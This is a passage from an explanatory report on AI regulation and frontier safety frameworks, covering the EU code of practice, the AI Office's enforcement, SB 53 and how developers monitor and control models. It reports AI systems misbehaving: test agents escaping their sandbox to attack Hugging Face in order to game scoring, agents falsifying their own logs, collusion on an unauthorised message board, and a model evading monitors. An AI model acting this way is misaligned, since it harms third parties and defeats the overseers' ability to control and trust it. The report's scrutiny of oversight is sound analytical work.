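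Qualified independent evaluators must also assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions: the developer has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Under the first exception, a company that releases several similar models a year might have outsiders examine only the earliest. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning, its internal activity and a version with few safeguards.

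**Model reports.** The developer sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time the model is released. The report describes the model and its expected uses, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer must update the model report when its justification no longer holds, for example because customers have given the model powerful new tools. The code requires the developer to publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office may know much more about a model than the companies building agents on it.

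**Incident reporting.** The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. Developers have two days after learning that their model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report can be brief. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code separates the first report from the analysis of causes because information is less certain when deadlines are shorter.

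Parts of the chapter deal with agents directly. Developers must consider a model's autonomy, ability to plan over long periods, access to tools and interactions with other AI systems. The safeguards they should consider include ways to identify agents and monitor incidents involving them.

### Who signed the code

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list has no explanation for the lower number.

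Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the code as "overreach". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and none of the best-known Chinese developers has signed since.

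Companies that didn't sign the code must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show compliance by other means. Meta's refusal to sign is therefore not evidence that it breaks the law. OpenAI signed, but that isn't evidence that it follows every measure in the code.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the year before, it had only informal discussions with developers. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were implementing it, but this statement is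 general and does not assess each company.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of the most advanced models. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. These requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that the office suspects a company of breaking the law.

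The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are more specific. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their practices.

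On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By early December, it had not announced any fine or any finding that either company had broken the rules.

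The cases may depend on whether the Act covers such incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exclusion covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports this view to some extent, because signatories accept that models should be evaluated throughout their life, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. The exclusion would be harder to invoke for any model that was already on sale when the incident happened.

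There is less independent evidence about compliance. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the published safety practices of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, with the code's requirements for evaluation and outside testing. The comparison covers only what the companies made public, not any fuller reports they may have sent to the AI Office.

Researchers and campaigners argued in an open letter in November 2026 that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Verification would require staff, and in June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. National authorities, which will supervise the refund agent and most recruitment agents, started slowly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*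 (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point.

### A trial of automatic compliance evidence

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues observe that most teams write their compliance documents separately from the software, so the evidence may be six months old when an auditor asks for it. They built a tool that produces evidence while a model is being trained or run.

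The tool uses OSCAL, a NIST format that lets computers read security requirements and test results. A compliance officer first writes a list of checks, giving each one a metric, a threshold, a reason for the threshold and the risk it addresses. The developer then adds a few lines to the program. When the program runs, the tool performs the checks, records the software and data used, and opens a task for every failed check. It can also stop the program.

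Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on two systems. The first predicted credit risk from 1,000 records in a public dataset. Before training, the tool compared groups by dividing one group's outcome rate by the other's. The ratio for gender was 0.818, just above the 0.80 threshold. For age it was 0.286, far below a more lenient threshold of 0.50. The researchers then adjusted the training to reduce gender bias. The resulting model was 79.5% accurate, and the difference between men's and women's rates was 1.2 percentage points. The age disparity remained because the adjustment had not addressed it, and the tool kept a task open for it.

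The trial also illustrates how much a result can depend on how a check is defined. The paper's breakdown by gender gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would have failed the 0.80 threshold. The paper does not explain why this differs from 0.818. Someone still has to check the figures, although a computer-readable record makes such a discrepancy easier to find.

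The second system was a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The tool produced 37 results across age and gender groups, but the paper doesn't give the scores. The researchers place this system in Annex III, although AI in medical devices normally falls under the rules for regulated products, which apply from August 2028.

Both trials show that a developer can generate part of a technical file automatically. No regulator or independent auditor judged whether the evidence was sufficient, and the lead author founded the company that maintains the tool. Neither system was an agent or used a language model. Checks during training would miss most of what matters for the recruitment agent, such as whether it opened the right application or followed a hidden instruction. The researchers propose assuring the models first and the agents afterwards. The second step would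 need its own tests, because a model can behave very differently inside an agent.

### Does the Act fit agents?

Critics argue that the Act is written for products with a fixed purpose and stable behaviour, which many agents lack. Nannini and colleagues, as summarised by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, contend that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in untraceable ways. An assessment before release describes the agent only as it was then. If the recruitment agent keeps notes on past hiring decisions and uses them to judge new applicants, it could behave differently six months later even if nobody has changed its software.

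General-purpose agents create another difficulty. Suppose the shop buys an office agent for writing emails and preparing spreadsheets, and a manager asks it to rank 200 job applicants. Under the Act, a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use such as recruitment takes on the developer's duties. The shop, perhaps without realising it, would then need a technical file for an agent it did not build. It could ask the supplier for information, but a supplier whose terms ruled out that use might have no relevant tests to share.

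The reply to the critics is that legal duties should depend on what a system is used for. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether an agent or a simple scoring formula made the decision, and a law based on uses does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. The European Commission holds that the existing definitions cover agents. Drift in an agent's behaviour is also partly a reason to apply the Act's requirements for logging and continued monitoring rather than abandon them. If a developer cannot trace why its agent's treatment of applicants has changed, the law arguably should keep that agent out of recruitment.

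This reply works well for agents with a defined job, but less well when the danger comes from what an agent can do, whatever its purpose. A coding agent that can delete a company's customer database may fall outside every high-risk category, and the Act would not require tests of its permissions. The code of practice makes developers of the most advanced models consider tools and autonomy, but those developers don't decide which permissions a customer grants an agent.

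The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. It has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. In November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for its advice.

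## Frontier developers' own safety frameworks and the state laws behind them

Companies that build the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks cover rare and very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI agent that wrongly issues a refund does far too little harm to meet that definition, though the model it runs on may well have been tested under the framework.

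METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks and define the point at which a risk became intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. OpenAI (2025) cited its framework, first published in December 2023, in a progress report on these promises. METR later counted 12 developers with a published policy.

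### From a threshold to a decision

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. The company tests whether a model is near the threshold. If it is, the company must put safeguards in place, and someone decides whether those safeguards are good enough for the model to be released.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new frontier model. Staff set scores in advance that indicate when the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses, with the best scaffolding available, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals and build good tools. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper tests, such as red-teaming by experts. The group then makes an overall judgement, and exceeding one of those scores is not conclusive.

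If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. The group recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework has two threshold levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

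### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for its hacking ability. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

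In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes how the monitoring works. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool calls. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring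 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company had also paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept testing the model. ExploitBench gives an agent 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the agent gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have encountered some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating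 system from an ordinary user account. An outside company, Irregular, also tested the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concludes that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In a test using requests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. Other tests gave the models a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added filters and monitoring outside the model, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

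OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. Since OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second layer of defence, these results weaken part of its case for release.

The framework calls for a measure of each safeguard's effectiveness and a level it must reach. *Path to Astra* gives the 91.5% refusal rate but not the minimum OpenAI would have accepted. Readers can see that Astra did better than Sol, but they can't tell from that figure whether it reached the required level.

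### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also use capability thresholds, but they differ from OpenAI's framework in what they cover and who makes the decisions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Misuse, plus a combined category for misalignment and AI research |
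| Timing | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | Before release, and during development if the risk justifies it | Throughout the model's life |
| Outside review | Compulsory only in limited cases | When OpenAI considers it warranted and suitable testers are available | Where required or appropriate |
| Decisions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal judgement |

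Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A model as good at hacking as Astra would trigger OpenAI's strictest safeguards but might not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds, although its skills would be relevant to the risk of sabotage. The frameworks therefore lack a common scale for comparing models.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Few models would meet that definition. Anthropic says it will work towards wider reviews, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors,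 can request one at any time. About once a year, an outsider also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

**Agents inside the company.** An agent can cause harm before release, especially if it writes the company's code or helps to train its successor. OpenAI's framework covers important agents that only its staff use, and requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Anthropic's risk reports must cover internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If a new internal model poses significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days, so agents could work inside Anthropic for weeks before outsiders learn of the added risk. In 2025, Google DeepMind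 extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research.

**Exceptions.** OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. It can also relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must approve it too.

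The board can also change the policy itself after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and it publishes each new version with a list of changes.

### Commitments weakened and strengthened

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule against releasing models above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it may seem. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would address political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The same revision strengthened the rules on internal use. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this much better than the previous version, but argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it generally doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards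 work.

Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following those recommendations unilaterally. For example, it recommends security strong enough to resist very capable attackers once models can help design novel biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses.

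Anthropic argues that a careful company that stopped alone could let less careful ones take the lead. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition will be hard to meet in a close race, when a pause would also set the company back most.

The revision also added requirements for Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and to report on whether it met those goals. Anthropic (2026) describes the revision as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders can now learn more about how Anthropic assesses risk, but the company no longer makes an unconditional promise to stop.

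Google DeepMind mainly expanded its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced more risk categories and a more detailed method for assessing them. The April 2026 update raised the security standard for models that could be misused, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the higher standard but calls the new governance section thin, and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

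OpenAI is revising its framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, poorly suited to the systems it now builds. The company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The research controls cover a period that tests tied to release can miss.

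### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card usually accompanies a model release. The card for Astra covers the model's training, its behaviour in tests, how its capabilities compare with OpenAI's thresholds, and its safeguards. OpenAI has since corrected some scores, explained the limits of its alignment tests and added appendices on other models, so readers need to check the card's change log.

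Much of the card covers Astra's behaviour as an agent, including whether it takes harmful actions through tools, loses data, makes unauthorised transactions or gets around controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol. Astra also resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. At that rate, about two in every 1,000 similar attacks would succeed, and the refund agent's $100 cap would limit the loss from each.

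These tests cover OpenAI's own scaffolding and selected tasks, not every agent that customers build. Even OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, appear only in an appendix to the model's card.

Anthropic publishes risk reports on a schedule instead of with each release. Each report must explain how harm could happen, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. It must also describe any cases where Anthropic departed from the practices in its previous report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, so some people outside senior management can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

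A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases. A safety case for an agent might argue that it cannot reach the internet, that it has shown no tendency to try, and that monitors would catch it if it tried. A reviewer can challenge each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour that is hard to cover in an argument written in advance.

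### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. If the refund agent followed the code, it would leave a $400 refund unpaid rather than split it into four payments to get around a rule.

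A frontier safety framework governs a company's decisions, such as whether to release a model. Microsoft's code, like Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how a model should act. The code contains no capability thresholds, and Microsoft would need tests to show that its models follow it. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

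### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two state laws turn parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
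| Main duties apply to | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same companies |
| Publication | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and information about models |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
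| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. Neither law's main duties apply to the online shop or to a small company that builds agents on someone else's model.

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of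 risk from internal use.

Developers must report some incidents even if no one is injured. For example, they must report when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes false statements about following it.

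SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, but it defines catastrophic risk. The definition includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if it arises in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The 50-person figure is far below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

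A company can also comply through a document other than its best-known safety policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework repeats the best-known policy's Critical cyber threshold almost word for word as "Tier 3" and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it omits the instruction to halt development. If OpenAI ignored that instruction, it might therefore break its best-known policy without breaking the one it wrote to comply with SB 53. Anthropic likewise handles the law's specific requirements in separate documents.

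The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and OpenAI published its compliance framework five months after the order. Congress could still override either state law, or a court could strike it down.

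### Who should set the thresholds?

Developers have good reasons to design their own tests. They know their models best and, when a test stops working, can replace it faster than a legislature could. For example, OpenAI found that some versions of Astra could infer the number of correct answers in a biology test from the name of a setting, "single_true", and has since retired the test. GovAI also credits developers' voluntary policies with serving as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

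The same freedom makes the results hard to trust. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which advocates a public registry of AI capabilities, acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about Astra, but objects that "Critical" is "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". The biology tests leave much room for judgement. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and concedes in the system card that setting them was difficult. Astra scored below all three, but a company under pressure to release could set a higher threshold next time.

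Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause supports the case for outside rules. If competition makes it impractical for one developer to stop, developers are least likely to keep to thresholds they set and enforce themselves when those thresholds matter most. Anthropic suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but hasn't said exactly where the first should be.

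Developers could keep designing and updating the tests while an outside body approved the pass marks before testing and judged the results afterwards. That body would need technical staff and access to unreleased models, and it would sometimes approve a poor test. But a developer could no longer lower the standard after seeing its model's score.

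## Whether frontier developers have kept to their frameworks

Outsiders can compare what frontier developers promise with what they publish, but they rarely see how the companies test and monitor models internally. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed much more than usual about its internal testing, including gaps in its monitoring.

### Two scorings based largely on disclosure

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on how far they have kept these commitments, using a detailed rubric that gives points for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53%.

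The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average score was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means only that a company has published nothing that earns points. It may still protect its weights, and it has some reason not to describe its security in detail. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify, and that they make more specific commitments, since a vague promise is hard to score.

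The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than kept promises. A panel of independent experts grades companies' safety practices, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Five companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Four of the areas bear most directly on frontier safety frameworks:

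| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | F |
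| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | F |

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition, though its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI and DeepSeek both fell from D to F.

The grades combine the quality of a company's rules with how openly it reports on them, so they don't measure compliance. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that drops a promise may get a lower grade, but its compliance could improve because it can no longer break that promise.

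Scores like these also leave out what companies do not disclose. OpenAI received its C+ for risk assessment days before its agents attacked another company during a test that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover.

### Late system cards and a disputed release

Some alleged breaches concern missing documents. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing it as experimental, and published its model card some weeks later. Both explanations relied on terms that the companies defined themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves less room for this because it uses computing power to define which models need a published report.

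In a later dispute over safeguards, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating its own Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so violating the framework could also break the law.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but applied the associated safeguards anyway. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misalignment, such as deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

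OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

That clarification is weak evidence of what the rule meant beforehand, because OpenAI published it along with the release it was defending. The boundary is also hard for outsiders to apply, because they have no agreed way to tell when a task amounts to long-range autonomy. In the same system card, OpenAI advertises the model's ability to take on long-running tasks involving research and tools. However, the Midas Project could not point to unambiguous wording either. No public ruling on the complaint is known, so the breach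 remains an allegation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full abilities, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have, and it relied on isolated test environments to contain them. The models escaped, broke into Hugging Face and later compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although they should have been unable to communicate with one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's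 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board in the hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

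OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff repaired the affected service without realising how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI then resumed the tests. The attack on Hugging Face began within days and lasted until 13 July.

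Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July led to its own discovery, and it disclosed its involvement two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

### What the outside investigators could check

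OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at the company's offices over three visits and could read about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far better access than outsiders usually get, and METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, what the agents did and why, and whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. METR did not verify OpenAI's separate report. METR's investigation is strong evidence of how the agents behaved, but it did not test whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

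OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

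METR found that agents had falsified some entries about their own actions in about 7% of the records it examined. These falsifications were small tests, but METR could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones. An auditor who reads only the log of tool calls could therefore be checking evidence that the agent has altered.

### What OpenAI's rules had covered

OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack, so less of its Preparedness Framework applied. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. If the research model was below that level, the company could have tested it with few safeguards without breaking this rule.

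OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of many frontier models in training and of most of the coding agents its staff used. It considered this work the riskiest. The monitoring did not cover the hacking tests, even though they gave capable models a reason to attack something.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Many frontier training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests | All training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
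| Containment | An isolated environment with access to a shared internal service | Stronger isolation, intended to prevent one breach from opening a path to the internet |
| Response | Staff saw early signs but did not recognise how serious they were | Clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond and who can stop or restart a run |
| Training | Some training rewarded complex cheating | More training to stop safely when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions |

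OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that ChatGPT's scaffolding and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. These figures suggest that OpenAI already had some effective protections but did not use them where it needed them. But both come from the company's own analysis after the breach, when its staff knew what to look for.

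Most of these changes are to OpenAI's research practices, and the framework itself still needed rewriting. Until a framework includes such controls, a company can relax them without violating the framework.

The incident also tested SB 53. OpenAI's framework for complying with that law covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models used internally that might get around human oversight. Agents that break out of a test environment seem close to the second group, but the wording does not make clear which internal cases count, or whether an unreleased model in a test would be one.

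According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state, because reportable incidents must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. KQED may be reading the exclusion too broadly. The law's rule on models that deceive their developer excludes only tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. A regulator could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

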